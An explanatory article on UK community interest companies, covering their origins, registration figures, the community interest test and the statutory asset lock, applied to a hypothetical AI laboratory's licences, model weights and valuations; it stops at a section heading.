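# UK community interest companies and statutory asset locks

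## What a community interest company is

A community interest company (CIC) is a British limited company that must work for the benefit of a community. It cannot give its assets away for private gain, and it may pay private investors only a capped share of its profits. Parliament created the form in Part 2 of the Companies (Audit, Investigations and Community Enterprise) Act 2004, and the first CIC registered in 2005. The Regulator of Community Interest Companies, who registers and supervises CICs, reported in an annual report (2025) that there were 37,081 by March 2025.

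Ministers proposed the community interest company (CIC) with childcare and community transport in mind, but an AI research organisation that wanted to tie itself to a public purpose could also register as one. The attraction is that the people who write a promise into a CIC's constitution cannot vote it away later, as they usually could in an ordinary company.

### Members, directors and limited liability

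A limited company is a legal person, separate from the people behind it. It owns property, signs contracts and borrows in its own name, and it continues to exist when those people leave. Its members are its closest equivalent to owners. They vote at general meetings, where a simple majority can remove a director and three-quarters of the votes can change the articles of association, the company's constitution. The directors run the business. In an ordinary company they must promote its success for the benefit of the members, but in a company that exists for some other purpose, such as a CIC, they must pursue that purpose instead. One person can be both the only member and the only director.

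"Limited" means that there is a limit to how much of the company's debts its members can have to pay. In a company limited by shares, the members are shareholders, who are liable only for whatever they still owe on their shares, according to the accountants' body ACCA. Shares usually carry votes and a right to dividends, which a company may pay only out of its distributable profits (broadly, the profits it has actually made over the years, less its losses). Shareholders can also sell their shares, which become worth more if the business grows.

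A company limited by guarantee has no shares, so its members have no stake to sell. They promise to contribute a small sum, typically £1, if the company fails. Company Law Club's *What is a company limited by guarantee* lists charities, clubs and community projects as the usual users, and most such companies do not distribute profits to their members.

Section 6 of the Companies Act 2006 allows founders to set up a CIC as a company limited by shares or by guarantee, and allows existing companies of either kind to become CICs. The choice between the two is permanent. According to the government's *Community Interest Companies Guidance*, a company limited by guarantee cannot later become a company limited by shares, so a laboratory that started with the guarantee form could never sell shares.

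### What the 2004 Act added

The Act left ordinary company law in place and laid four things over it.

A community interest company (CIC) must satisfy the community interest test for as long as it exists. It meets the test if a reasonable person might consider that it carries on its activities for the benefit of the community.

A community interest company (CIC) has an asset lock, a set of rules that stop its assets and surpluses from passing into private hands for less than they are worth. The company can transfer assets for full consideration, meaning payment equal to their market value. It can also transfer them to another asset-locked body, such as a charity or another CIC, or use them for the community's benefit.

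A community interest company may not pay more than 35% of its distributable profits as dividends to private shareholders. A separate cap of 20% applies to interest that rises or falls with the company's performance.

The Regulator decides whether a company qualifies as a community interest company, receives a public report from it every year, and has powers to investigate it and replace its directors.

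Members cannot vote any of this out. The guidance lists two exits from CIC status: dissolve the company, or convert it into a charity.

### Where the form came from

*Lessons from the Community Interest Company* (Boeger, Burgess and Ellison, 2018) describes the gap that the CIC was meant to fill; Burgess had earlier been the Regulator. Around 2000, people who wanted to run a business for a social purpose had poor options. A charity's assets were safe, but its founder had to hand control to a board of trustees and accept close regulation. Industrial and provident societies, the legal form behind many co-operatives, lacked an adequate asset lock. Once a society was doing well, a group of members could vote to turn it into a company and extract the assets. An ordinary company limited by guarantee had the same weakness, since whoever controlled the votes could change the rules and run it for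 profit.

When the Act passed in 2004, the Law Gazette reported that Stephen Lloyd, a charity lawyer at the London firm Bates Wells & Braithwaite, had come up with the concept together with the barrister Roger Warren-Evans. Lloyd usually gets the credit, and later accounts often leave out Warren-Evans. Ashton's *20 years of the CIC* repeats Lloyd's own account that the two men came up with the idea "over a bottle of claret" in a wine bar.

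Ashton, who advises social enterprises, criticises the introduction of the community interest company. Ashton argues that nobody in the sector had asked for a new legal form, and that any company could already have written social objects, an asset lock and a limit on dividends into its constitution. That is true, but a company could not easily stop its future members from removing those clauses, which is the weakness Boeger and colleagues describe.

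The government took up the idea quickly. A Cabinet Office Strategy Unit report, *Private Action, Public Benefit*, outlined it in September 2002, and a consultation paper followed on 26 March 2003. Hewitt (2003), the minister who launched the consultation, told Parliament that the new type of company would offer "an assured lock on profits and assets", with a ceiling on dividends and an independent regulator. Investors would be able to influence a CIC's direction but not control it. UK Fundraising reported that the consultation drew 134 formal responses, and in October the government told Parliament that the reaction had been "extremely positive" (Hansard, 2003).

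Lloyd, a lawyer and one of the CIC's inventors, was less pleased with the result. In 2004 Lloyd told the Law Gazette of fears that government bureaucracy would "kill it off" and that the limits on what a CIC could pay on bonds and redeemable preference shares would put people off using it. Lloyd also said that the original idea had been to suit large organisations as much as small ones. By 2011 Lloyd was pressing the government for another legal form, one with a social purpose that would also allow financial returns to private investors, according to Civil Society's *Stephen Lloyd moots new legal structure for hybrid social businesses* (2011). Lloyd evidently thought that the CIC left a good deal of private capital out of reach.

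The Regulator's office opened on 25 July 2005. In a farewell post, *The tools are on the bar*, deputy Regulator Horrell (2016) recalls that the first company on the register was Talentstar, which looked for young musicians in the North East of England. Parliament had expected about 200 applications a year.

### The companies on the register

For the first few months that guess was about right. After that it was far too low, as the Regulator's figures show.

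| Year to March | Approved | Dissolved | On the register at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 (from August 2005) | 208 | 0 | 208 |
| 2010 | 1,296 | 372 | 3,572 |
| 2015 | 2,569 | 1,104 | 10,639 |
| 2020 | 5,106 | 1,894 | 18,904 |
| 2021 | 6,838 | 1,792 | 23,887 |
| 2025 | 8,376 | 3,832 | 37,081 |

The register grew by about 14% in the last of those years. The Regulator's report gives 12%, apparently because it divides the increase by the closing total instead of the opening one. *We need pumped up CICs regulation, not a watered-down watchdog* (Preston, 2026) puts the number at nearly 40,000 by May 2026.

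Pioneers Post's *Record number of community interest companies amid rise of grant funds* (2021) reported that the Regulator at the time attributed the jump in approvals in 2020–21 largely to the pandemic. The pandemic can only be part of the explanation, because approvals had already risen from 3,217 to 5,106 the year before, and nearly all of that year fell before the first lockdown.

CICs are still a very small part of British business. The company register held 5,427,787 companies in March 2025, according to Companies House's *Companies register activities April 2024 to March 2025* (2025), so fewer than one in a hundred is a CIC. The Regulator's office has approved about 65,600 CICs since 2005, and a little over half remain. About 10% of CICs dissolved in 2024–25, compared with roughly 13% of all registered companies. Social Enterprise UK's *Community Interest Company registration growing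 more than other business forms* also found that CICs dissolve at a lower rate than other businesses, though the ones that do dissolve tend to be younger. Boeger and colleagues report that most CICs that dissolve do so within two years, and that the most common reason they give is that they could not raise money.

The companies that the Regulator profiled in 2025 give a fair idea of what CICs do. Market Harborough Fixers teaches people to mend toasters and lamps, and counted 147 participants and 2,301 volunteer hours. Active Youth NI runs exercise sessions for children and gets around 70% of its income from paid services and the rest from grants. The UK Third and Civil Society Sector Database, a research project, has extracted the founding statements of 62,088 CICs registered between 2005 and 2025. Education and training was once the largest category of activity but has shrunk as a share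 of new companies, while health has grown. These statements record founders' plans, which may differ from what they went on to do.

Some CICs are large. Bristol Community Health had a turnover of £45m and 1,100 staff when Horrell wrote in 2016. Most of the biggest CICs are former public services, mainly from the NHS. This is a little odd, given that Hewitt had told Parliament the government did not intend CICs to deliver core services such as hospitals.

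Twenty years of CICs provide very little evidence about how one behaves when outside investors have put in a great deal of money and want several times as much back. An AI laboratory would probably be in that position. The big health CICs depend on public contracts. When Boeger and colleagues wrote, about three-quarters of all CICs were limited by guarantee and so had no shareholders, and few of the rest had ever paid a dividend.

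### Four pressures on an AI laboratory

An invented AI laboratory, called the example laboratory from here on, registers as a CIC limited by shares. Its objects (the clause in its articles that states its purpose) commit it to AI research for the public benefit. Investors pay £100m for shares. Some years later, the laboratory has distributable profits of £200m a year and the business is worth £2bn. In an ordinary company, the shareholders could take up to £200m a year in dividends, or sell the business for twenty times what they invested.

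The most obvious pressure on such a company comes from investors who want returns, and they can apply it without breaking any rule. If a laboratory needs another £100m for computing power, whoever provides it can make the money conditional on more products and less open research. The dividend cap reduces what investors can gain by applying this pressure, but it also gives them a reason to invest elsewhere, which was roughly Lloyd's complaint.

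Suppose a large technology company offers £2bn, the full market value, for the laboratory's models, patents and research teams. The paper *The Community Interest Company* describes the asset lock as a way to keep successful social enterprises from "becoming corporate targets". The lock removes most of the private profit from selling, but it permits transfers at full market value. The technology could therefore go to a buyer with no community purpose, as long as the money stayed with the laboratory's community purpose.

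Insiders can also take money out through their salaries. A company deducts salaries before it calculates profit, so a cap on dividends does not limit them. If the example laboratory raised the pay of its directors and senior staff by £50m a year, its annual profits would fall from £200m to £150m (ignoring tax) without it declaring any dividends. Boeger and colleagues note the concern that directors might use high salaries in this way because they cannot take money out by other means. The guidance says that directors' pay should never be more than is reasonable, which is hard to apply in a field where rival employers bid for the same few people.

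The last pressure is a gradual change of aims, which may involve no single decision that anyone could object to. The example laboratory might begin by publishing everything, hold back one model for safety reasons and the next for commercial ones, and be selling software to banks ten years later under the same objects clause. A formal change of purpose is easier to police than a gradual one, which needs no amendment to the objects clause. *Proposals for a community interest company*, by the law firm CMS, summarises the 2003 proposals, under which a CIC would need the regulator's approval for a formal change. Ashton thinks CICs are especially prone to gradual change as one set of managers succeeds another, because a single person can control the company and the community it serves has no right to take part in its decisions.

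## Passing the community interest test

The founders of an AI laboratory can do most to prevent a gradual change of aims when they first write down what the company is for. They do this in the articles, which bind the company, and in a community interest statement, where they explain who will benefit. The Regulator reads both before the company can exist.

### Registering a new CIC

The founders apply to Companies House, the agency that keeps the company register. According to the CIC Regulator's *Information Pack* (2026), they need a memorandum of association (a short declaration that they want to form the company), the articles, form IN01 with details of the directors and registered office, and form CIC36, which contains the community interest statement. Unlike an ordinary company, a CIC cannot rely on the government's default articles, because its articles must include the asset lock,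 but the Regulator offers free model articles.

The founders use form CIC36 to describe what the company will do, whom it will help and how. The *Community Interest Company Regulations 2005* require every first director to sign this statement and to declare that the company will not be a political party, a political campaigning organisation or a subsidiary of either.

The registrar of companies then holds the application and sends copies to the Regulator. Under Part 2 of the *Companies (Audit, Investigations and Community Enterprise) Act 2004*, the Regulator decides whether the articles comply, whether the name ends in "community interest company" or "c.i.c.", and whether the company will satisfy the community interest test and is outside the excluded categories. If the company qualifies, the registrar incorporates it and issues a certificate that is conclusive evidence of its CIC status.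 Because of the Regulator's review, founders cannot use Companies House's same-day service.

Registration costs £115 online or £139 on paper. Until 1 February 2026 the prices were £65 and £86, according to the government's *Update regarding Companies house fee changes* (2025). Only £15 of the fee goes to the Regulator.

The Regulator's annual report counts approvals but not refusals or withdrawn applications, so it can't be used to calculate an approval rate. The accounts suggest how closely staff can examine applications. The office spent £380,212 in 2024–25, about £45 for each approval, and also had to handle 23,202 annual reports from existing CICs. Charities face a slower process. The Charity Commission received 11,759 applications in 2025–26 and registered 4,650 charities, according to the law firm Stone King's *Charity Commission caseload issues continue*, but the difference includes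 an unknown number of withdrawn and delayed applications as well as refusals.

### Converting an existing company

A laboratory that already trades as an ordinary company can convert to a CIC. Its members pass special resolutions to convert, amend the articles and change the name, each of which needs three-quarters of the votes cast. The company sends the resolutions to Companies House with the new articles, a change-of-name form, the £45 fee and form CIC37, which contains the community interest statement for conversions. The Regulator then applies the same test as for a new company.

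Conversion takes away the shareholders' chance of unlimited dividends, so the Act lets objectors challenge it in court. Holders of at least 15% of the shares, or of any one class of shares, who did not vote for the resolutions have 28 days to ask a court to cancel them. In a company limited by guarantee, 15% of the members can do the same. The court must cancel or confirm the resolutions, and it can order the company to buy the objectors' shares.

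A laboratory with outside investors would have to take this seriously, because venture investors usually hold their own class of shares. If that class made up a fifth of the company, a fund with only 3% of all the shares would hold 15% of the class and could go to court. In a laboratory worth £2bn, buying that fund out at market value would cost £60m. The company can avoid the 28-day wait if enough members vote in favour that the rest could not reach 15%.

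The Regulator reports that 3,163 companies have converted into CICs since 2005, about one in twenty of all approvals. The number for the latest year is unclear, because the annual report lists 120 conversions into CICs in its text but 120 conversions out of them in its table. Charities can convert too, with the consent of their own regulator, except in Northern Ireland, where the law forbids it.

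### The wording of the test

The test turns on two phrases in the Act: "a reasonable person might consider" and "for the benefit of the community".

The reasonable person is an imaginary, sensible outsider whom lawyers use as a standard. The founders' belief in their project is therefore not enough to pass the test, and the Regulator's personal dislike of it is not a reason to refuse. The Regulator describes the job as judging what the company will probably do and what reasonable people might think of it.

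The wording "might consider" makes the test much easier to pass. Applicants need only show that a reasonable person could think the company will benefit the community, even if other reasonable people would disagree. They do not have to prove that it will, or that most people would expect it to.

The test applies to the company's activities, but an activity need not help anyone directly if it contributes to a purpose that does. The Regulator gives the example of a manufacturer whose product has no particular community value but whose profits go to community purposes. On that reasoning, a laboratory could sell advertising software and pass the test by spending the profits on safety research.

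The community can be the whole population or a section of it, in the UK or anywhere else. Under the 2005 Regulations, a group could count as a section if its members shared "a readily identifiable characteristic" that other people lacked. Under the *Community Interest Company (Amendment) Regulations 2009*, which tightened this rule slightly, the group must still have something in common that sets it apart, and a reasonable person must also be able to see it as a section of the community. The Department for Business, Innovation and Skills' *Explanatory Memorandum to the Community Interest Company (Amendment) Regulations 2009* (2009) lists this among the main changes.

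The Regulator's examples of acceptable communities include the residents of a town, redundant car workers and small-scale growers in Africa. "My family" and "regular drinkers of ABC beer" would probably fail the test. Subscribers to one laboratory's chatbot are very similar to the beer drinkers, so a laboratory would do better to name a wider group.

An activity also fails if a reasonable person might consider that it benefits only the members of one body or the employees of one employer. Without this rule almost any business could qualify, since companies try to benefit their shareholders and pay their staff. An activity that benefits such a group can still pass if it also benefits other people. The Regulator says that a bulk-buying discount scheme for a firm's employees would fail, while a staff sports club could pass if it opened its facilities to local people. An AI laboratory that did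 research solely for the technology company that owned it would fail, but it would probably pass if it published a useful part of that research.

### Political campaigning and AI policy

Political parties, political campaigning organisations and their subsidiaries cannot be CICs. The 2005 Regulations also list political activities that do not count as benefiting the community, even if a reasonable person would think they do. These include promoting or opposing changes to any country's law or to the policy of a governmental or public authority, supporting a party or a political campaigning organisation, and trying to influence voters. Since 2009 the definition of a governmental authority has included inter-governmental organisations, so campaigning to change United Nations policy on AI would also be a political activity under the Regulations.

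The Regulator explains the rule as a way to avoid judging the merits of political aims. The rule applies equally to a laboratory that lobbies for stricter AI laws and one that lobbies against them.

The Regulations make an exception for political activity that is incidental to other work, provided that the other work benefits the community and is not itself incidental to politics. They set no percentage limit on time or money, so a laboratory would have to judge how much political activity it could carry out.

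Publishing the results of safety tests, or explaining to members of Parliament how a model works, should not count as political activity, because neither promotes a change in the law. Recommending compulsory testing in reply to a government consultation does, but it would probably be incidental if the recommendation came out of the laboratory's own research and took up a small part of its time. That gets harder to argue once the laboratory has a permanent lobbying team or pays for advertisements supporting a bill. Giving money to a group that campaigns for AI regulation is also a political activity, even if the laboratory's staff never speak to a politician.

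A think tank that did research mainly to win a change in AI law would fail the test, however good the research was, because the research would be incidental to the campaign. It would probably also meet the definition of a political campaigning organisation, which covers anyone whose campaigning is more than incidental to their other activities. Founders who want to campaign seriously would be safer setting up a separate organisation with its own funding. The Regulator received 36 complaints about CICs in 2024–25, five of them about political activity.

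### Two statements for an AI laboratory

Suppose the example laboratory's founders draft two versions of their community interest statement. The headings in this table follow the CIC Regulator's *Application to alter the objects of a Community Interest Company*, a form that includes a complete community interest statement.

| Heading | Vague version | Specific version |
|---|---|---|
| Who will benefit | Humanity | The general public, in the UK and abroad |
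| Activities | Developing AI for humanity | Testing AI models for dangerous abilities and publishing the methods and results; releasing the company's own models only after an outside evaluator has tested them for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks |
| How the community will benefit | Advanced AI will improve science, medicine and everyday life | Developers and governments will find dangerous faults sooner, and the public will not be exposed to models that no outsider has tested |
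| Use of any surplus | More AI research | More safety research, including grants to universities |

The specific version should pass easily. The Regulator lists research into environmental pollution as work that suggests a benefit to the whole community, and research into dangerous AI is very similar.

The vague version would probably pass too. Humanity is an acceptable community, because the whole population is. It is enough that one reasonable person might expect advanced AI to produce new medicines, even if another might expect it to put millions of people out of work. The Regulator might well ask for more detail, since applicants are supposed to give as much as possible and explain how they differ from a commercial company selling something similar. The founders could answer that surpluses would pay for research instead of enriching shareholders, and they would not have to promise anything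 about safety.

Other laboratories could pass with contradictory promises. One might promise to release every model openly so that no single company controls the technology, while another might promise never to release a model because criminals could misuse it. A reasonable person might consider either policy beneficial. The test keeps out companies that benefit only their insiders, but it provides very little basis for choosing between views of what benefits people. This hardly matters for organisations that repair toasters or teach swimming, but in AI it leaves the main disagreement for the founders to decide.

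The best argument that the test could do more rests on a passage about harm in the Regulator's pack. Under that passage, an otherwise beneficial activity may fail if a reasonable person might consider that it damages the community, or some other community. Read literally, this low standard would count against the applicant. Plenty of reasonable people think that building more powerful AI is dangerous, so the Regulator could refuse almost any laboratory that does it. But the pack is presented as guidance, not as a statement of the law, and the test in the Act has no separate provision about harm. The Regulator also describes the task as "facilitating the formation of CICs", and refusing a laboratory because of a disputed forecast about AI would depart sharply from that approach.

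Founders whose application fails can appeal to the Appeal Officer, who is appointed by the Secretary of State and independent of the Regulator. They must argue that the Regulator made a material error of law or fact. The Appeal Officer can dismiss the appeal, allow it or send the case back to the Regulator with binding rulings. Such rulings would be the best evidence of what passes the test, but a search found none, though some may exist. The next best evidence is the Regulator's own examples, which involve sports clubs and beer drinkers.

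### Writing and changing the objects

The promises in the specific statement would be much weaker if they appeared only on form CIC36, because departing from the statement is not in itself a ground under the 2004 Act for the Regulator to replace directors. The founders would need to put the promises in the articles to make them binding.

They can do so freely, because a CIC need not adopt any particular objects clause. Section 31 of the Companies Act 2006 (reproduced by the legal information service Better Regulation) leaves a company's objects unrestricted unless its articles specifically restrict them. The laboratory could therefore write a clause that covers almost any business involving AI, or one limited to safety research and to products that an outside evaluator has tested.

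The narrow clause would bind the directors more tightly than the test does. Directors must follow the company's constitution, so if they released an untested model, a member could ask a court to intervene. Under a broad clause, the directors would have a good defence if a reasonable person might consider the release good for everyone, but this would not help them under the narrow clause.

A narrow clause adds less to the Regulator's powers. The Regulator can act against a CIC with community interest objects if it "is not carrying on any activities in pursuit of those objects". If the laboratory spent £1m a year on published safety research and £100m on software for banks, it would still be pursuing its objects through the research, so the Regulator would need another ground, such as mismanagement.

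Members can also change the clause. They pass a special resolution, and the company applies to the Regulator on form CIC14 with the new articles and a new community interest statement. Every director must sign, and the company must describe what it did to notify the people its activities affect. The change takes effect only when the Regulator has approved it and the registrar has entered it on the register.

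Under the 2005 Regulations, the Regulator may approve a company's new objects if its articles still comply, it will still satisfy the community interest test, and it has taken reasonable steps to inform the people affected. Those people have no vote on the change, and the Regulations give them no right to appeal against an approval, although the company can appeal against a refusal.

The Regulator does not have to decide whether the new purpose is as good as the old one or similar to it. Since "AI for humanity" would probably pass the test on a first application, it would probably pass as a replacement too. Members with three-quarters of the votes could then drop the promise of outside testing, and the company would remain a CIC.

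Ordinary company law lets founders make a particular clause harder to change by setting a stricter condition in the articles than a special resolution. For example, they could require 95% of the votes, so that any holder of more than 5% could block a change. For a laboratory that cares about specific limits on what it releases, such a condition would give more protection than the Regulator's approval.

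## Writing the asset lock

Even an objects clause that is hard to change only restricts what a laboratory does. It would not clearly stop the directors from selling a valuable model to a friend's company for £1. The asset lock is meant to prevent such sales, and founders have to copy most of it word for word from the regulations.

### The compulsory wording

Section 30 of the 2004 Act forbids a CIC to distribute assets to its members unless regulations authorise it, and allows ministers to limit the amounts. On its own, this would leave the directors free to give assets to non-members. Section 32 closes that gap indirectly by requiring every CIC to include in its articles whatever provisions the regulations prescribe.

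The 2005 Regulations prescribe three versions of the asset lock. Companies limited by guarantee use Schedule 1. Companies with shares choose between Schedule 2, which allows dividends only to asset-locked bodies, and Schedule 3, which also allows capped dividends to private investors. The Schedule 1 text, *Provisions Prescribed for the Memorandum or Articles of a Community Interest Company*, opens with the basic rule: "The company shall not transfer any of its assets other than for full consideration." It then makes exceptions for transfers to other asset-locked bodies and transfers that benefit the community. Schedule 3 has the same rule and exceptions, and adds exceptions for dividends, payments to shareholders for their shares, and distributions when the company closes.

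The definition of "transfer" covers "every description of disposition, payment, release or distribution", and also the creation or ending of a right over property. A CIC can therefore breach the lock without selling anything, for example by writing off a debt, paying an inflated invoice or granting someone a cheap option to buy a patent.

A CIC must include this wording at all times, and under section 32 any article that conflicts with it has no effect to the extent of the conflict. Members can add stricter rules. For example, the Regulations let a company narrow the list of recipients to charities, and a laboratory could also ban exclusive licences of its models. Such additions are less secure than the compulsory wording because the Regulator has to approve changes to a company's objects but not to its other articles. Members with three-quarters of the votes could therefore remove an extra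 restriction unless the founders had made it harder to change.

### When assets may leave

A CIC can sell anything it owns to anyone who pays the market price. The official guidance states that "no assets can be transferred from a CIC to a limited company", which can't be right as written. The prescribed article does not restrict who may buy at full value, and the same guidance later lists sales at full market value among the permitted transfers. The statement would also stop one CIC from giving a van to another, because a CIC is itself a limited company.

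The guidance also rules out transfers to directors, members and shareholders unless they pay full value. Even then, ordinary company law usually requires the members to approve the sale of a substantial asset to a director or someone connected with one.

A CIC can also transfer assets for less than they are worth, or for nothing, to an asset-locked body named in its articles. That body can be a charity, another CIC, an equivalent body abroad or, since the 2009 amendments, a registered society with a statutory restriction on the use of its assets. *CIC model constitutions*, a government page, confirms that a CIC can name as many bodies as it likes, but not itself. A US non-profit might count as an equivalent, and the Regulator's office asks for proof. *Asset-locked body*, a 2019 post on the office's blog, adds that a CIC need not notify the organisations it names, though the office encourages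 this as a courtesy.

Founders may overlook that the named body can receive assets at any time, not only when the company closes. These transfers don't need the Regulator's consent, and the named body will use the assets for its own objects. Suppose the example laboratory's members set up a second CIC "to develop AI for humanity" and amend the laboratory's articles to name it. The laboratory could then give the second CIC all its models for free. Nobody would have made a private profit, but the promise of outside testing in the laboratory's objects would not bind the new owner.

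A CIC needs consent from the Regulator of Community Interest Companies to transfer anything for less than full value to an asset-locked body that its articles do not name. A director applies using the Regulator's form, *CIC 53 Consent to asset transfer other than for full consideration*. It has spaces for the asset, its full value "and how determined", the recipient, the price and brief reasons. The form does not go on the public record.

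Finally, a CIC can transfer assets to people or organisations that are not asset-locked bodies if the transfer is for the benefit of the community. It could give laptops to schoolchildren or a grant to an independent researcher. The prescribed article uses the Act's definition of "community" but not the phrase "a reasonable person might consider". On this wording, the transfer must actually be for the community's benefit, which is a stricter standard than the one for registration.

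The guidance is least precise about whether this last kind of transfer needs consent. One passage requires the Regulator's approval for "any transfers for the benefit of the community", and another requires it for every transfer below full value. The Regulations require consent only for gifts to asset-locked bodies that the articles do not name, and form CIC53 applies only to those gifts. Later amendments did not change this rule. The 2009 changes added to the list of possible recipients, *The Community Interest Company (Amendment) Regulations 2012* dealt with delivery of the annual CIC report, and *The Community Interest Company (Amendment) Regulations 2014* dealt with dividends.

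| Transfer | Regulator's consent | Value in the CIC report |
|---|---|---|
| To anyone, at market value | No | No |
| Below market value, to a named asset-locked body | No | Yes |
| Below market value, to any other asset-locked body | Yes | Yes |
| Below market value, to anyone else, for the community's benefit | No | Yes |
| Below market value, to anyone else, for private benefit | Forbidden | Forbidden |

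Under these rules, a laboratory that plans to fund research at British universities, most of which are charities, would have to name each charitable university in its articles or get consent before making a grant. Oddly, it could give the same money to a researcher working alone without consent.

### Paying shareholders for their shares

Dividends have their own cap, but the lock also has to cover the other ways a company can pay its shareholders. An ordinary company can buy back its shares at their current value, or reduce its share capital and return the money. Without limits on buybacks and capital reductions, a CIC could use them to pass its growth in value to investors.

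Regulation 24 of the 2005 Regulations therefore stops a CIC from paying more than a share's paid-up value when it redeems or buys the share. Paid-up value includes any premium, which is the amount the investor paid the company above the share's face value. Regulation 25 applies the same limit to capital reductions and also lets a company cancel amounts that members still owe on their shares. One page of the CIC Regulator's information pack wrongly appears to allow reductions that pay out "more than the paid up value", but the next page gives the rule correctly.

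Suppose the example laboratory raised its £100m by selling a million shares with a face value of £1 for £100 each. The business is now worth £2bn, or £2,000 a share, but the laboratory can pay no more than £100 to buy a share back.

The Regulator's model *Articles of Association* for small companies limited by shares are much harsher. They set the buy-back price at face value, so an investor who had paid £10m for shares with a face value of £100,000 would get back £100,000. They also allow the company to issue shares only to directors. A laboratory with outside investors would have to rewrite both clauses, which the Regulations allow.

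These ceilings apply to payments by the company. Because shareholders own their shares, they can sell them to other investors at any agreed price, although the dividend cap reduces what a buyer would pay. The directors may refuse to register a new shareholder they do not approve of.

### Directors' pay

Salaries count as transfers, so the company must get full value for them in work. The CIC Regulator warns in its guidance that a CIC paying directors "more than they are really worth" to it and its community may well be breaching the lock. The Regulator applies the same principle to other staff, whose pay must not be disproportionately high for their abilities and the work they do. A company could also lose its CIC status over very high pay, since a reasonable person might conclude that it existed to benefit its insiders.

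The example laboratory might add £50m a year to the pay of its directors and senior staff. If rival laboratories would pay the same people as much, the increase is probably full consideration for their work, which the lock permits. If half of it went to a founder who came in one day a week, that half would probably be a breach. Because AI salaries are so high, a comparison with the market permits pay that most people would consider enormous, though it works well enough for the manager of a community café. The Regulator also looks at whether the company can afford the pay and still put most of its surplus towards the community.

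The directors normally make this judgement about themselves. Under the Regulator's model *Articles of Association* for large companies limited by guarantee, the directors decide their own pay. A director with a conflict of interest must leave the vote unless the other directors authorise that director to stay and take part. The model for share companies expressly makes pay subject to the asset lock. The guarantee version omits those words, but this should make no difference because the lock overrides any conflicting article.

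A bigger gap in both models is that directors do not have to account to the CIC for pay they receive from its subsidiaries, or from other companies in which it has an interest, unless the board decides otherwise. A director could take a modest salary from the laboratory and a very large one from its commercial affiliate. The second salary would not be a transfer by the CIC, but the laboratory would breach the lock if it funded that salary by giving the affiliate money or technology for less than market value.

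### What an AI laboratory owns

The most valuable thing an AI laboratory has may be a file of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable computers. The Regulations define "transfer" but not "asset", and English law does not usually treat information as property. Even so, a court would probably count weights as an asset, since the lock also covers cash and "every description of disposition". Handing over a copy would then be a transfer even if the laboratory kept the original.

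Copyright protects code, and an employer normally owns the copyright in code its employees write. A contractor normally keeps the copyright unless the contract transfers it. The laboratory often licenses its data from someone else, and may then have very little to transfer. Patents and trade marks are property that a company can sell or license. A free licence to use the laboratory's name could be worth a lot to a commercial affiliate that wanted to benefit from its reputation for safety.

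Computing contracts are easy to overlook. Suppose the laboratory has the right to rent 1,000 AI chips for £1 an hour each, and the market price rises to £3. Over a year of continuous use, the contract saves £2 × 1,000 × 8,760 hours, or about £17.5m. If the laboratory signed the contract over to an affiliate for nothing, it would give away that saving for each year left on the contract.

A CIC can also lose value by overpaying for services. The CIC Regulator says that management and service charges must represent value for money, particularly if the provider is an associate that is not an asset-locked body. A cloud company that had invested in the laboratory could not get round the dividend cap by inflating its computing bills.

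The asset lock protects only what the CIC owns. The guidance allows people to lend assets to a CIC under a written agreement and keep ownership of them. If a founder kept the patents and an investor owned the computers, the laboratory could have a valid asset lock that protected very little. Founders who want the lock to cover the important rights should transfer them to the company at the start.

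### Licences, open release and departing researchers

Suppose the laboratory grants an affiliate, an ordinary company owned by its investors, an exclusive worldwide licence to a new model. The laboratory still owns the model, but the licence creates a right over it and so is almost certainly a transfer. If the licence is worth £200m and the affiliate pays £10m, the laboratory has given away £190m in breach of the lock. It might argue that the affiliate will bring useful products to the public sooner, but it would struggle to explain why that required a discount and an exclusive licence.

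The lock permits the deal if the affiliate pays the full £200m, but it protects only the licence's value on the day of the transfer. Suppose the £200m reflected a one-in-ten chance that the licence would be worth £2bn and a nine-in-ten chance that it would be worth nothing. If the model succeeds, the affiliate's owners gain £1.8bn, with no cap on their dividends and no breach by the laboratory. If it fails, they lose the £200m, which the laboratory keeps. A laboratory that wants a share of later growth has to negotiate for it, through a royalty, a short licence or a right to renegotiate the price.

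A free public release fits the asset lock much more easily, even though the laboratory gives a valuable asset to everyone, including its richest competitors, and receives nothing. The company can treat the release as a transfer for the benefit of the community and does not need consent. The prescribed article does not require that only the community benefit. The laboratory could therefore publish for free a model that it could not sell to one company for £5m.

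The directors would still need a good reason to believe that the release was beneficial, and they should record why they thought the benefits outweighed the harms. Releasing a model that gave criminals practical help with cyberattacks would be hard to defend. The laboratory would also have to put a fair estimate of the model's value in its CIC report. The right figure is not obvious, because a model that could have sold for £500m the day before may have no sale price once anyone can download it.

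A laboratory can share a model's benefits without releasing the weights by letting charities use the model on the laboratory's computers at a low price. The CIC Regulator has no objection to a CIC providing services below the market rate if the CIC covers its outgoings and obeys other laws, such as those on unfair competition.

The rules are harder to apply to departing researchers. If twenty of them join a rival, the laboratory has not transferred anything, because it does not own its employees. English law generally lets them use their skill and general knowledge in a new job, but the laboratory can sue if they take code or trade secrets. The lock would apply if the directors waived those claims, or released the researchers from enforceable contract terms, for less than the rights were worth.

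A buyer could pay a fair price for a non-exclusive licence to the laboratory's models and hire most of the research team in the same week. If the business was worth £2bn with its team and £300m without it, it would lose £1.7bn of value, and the asset lock would apply only to the price of the licence.

### Valuing an unreleased model

Valuers usually look at what an asset cost, what similar assets have sold for, or how much income it is likely to produce. All three methods are hard to apply to an unreleased AI model. Its cost is a poor guide to its value, because a failed model can cost as much to train as a successful one. Comparable sales are scarce because developers usually sell either access to a model or the whole business, and rarely sell a model outright.

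That leaves income. Suppose the laboratory spent £50m on training, and one valuer expects the model to earn £40m a year for two years before a better one replaces it. Another expects £200m a year for five years. Both discount future income at 20% a year to allow for risk and delay. The present value is the sum of each year's income divided by 1.2 for every year of waiting:

- £40m for two years: 40/1.2 + 40/1.2² = about £61m.
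- £200m for five years: 200/1.2 + 200/1.2² + … + 200/1.2⁵ = about £598m.

Neither forecast is absurd for a model that nobody outside the laboratory has used, but one value is almost ten times the other. Directors who wanted to favour an affiliate could choose a cautious forecast and call £61m full consideration without lying.

Bids from several unconnected buyers would be better evidence of the model's value than any forecast. But buyers would want to test the model first, and they might learn some of what they were supposed to be paying for from the tests or from an explanation of how the laboratory trained it. The bids could also be out of date after a few months.

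If the laboratory decides that a model is too dangerous to release, the model will earn it nothing, but a less careful company might offer hundreds of millions of pounds for it. The lock would still require the laboratory to charge an affiliate the market price, even if the laboratory had no use for the model itself. It would also allow a sale to the less careful company at the full price. Only the objects clause, or another restriction that the founders had written, could stop that sale.

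### Who would check the price

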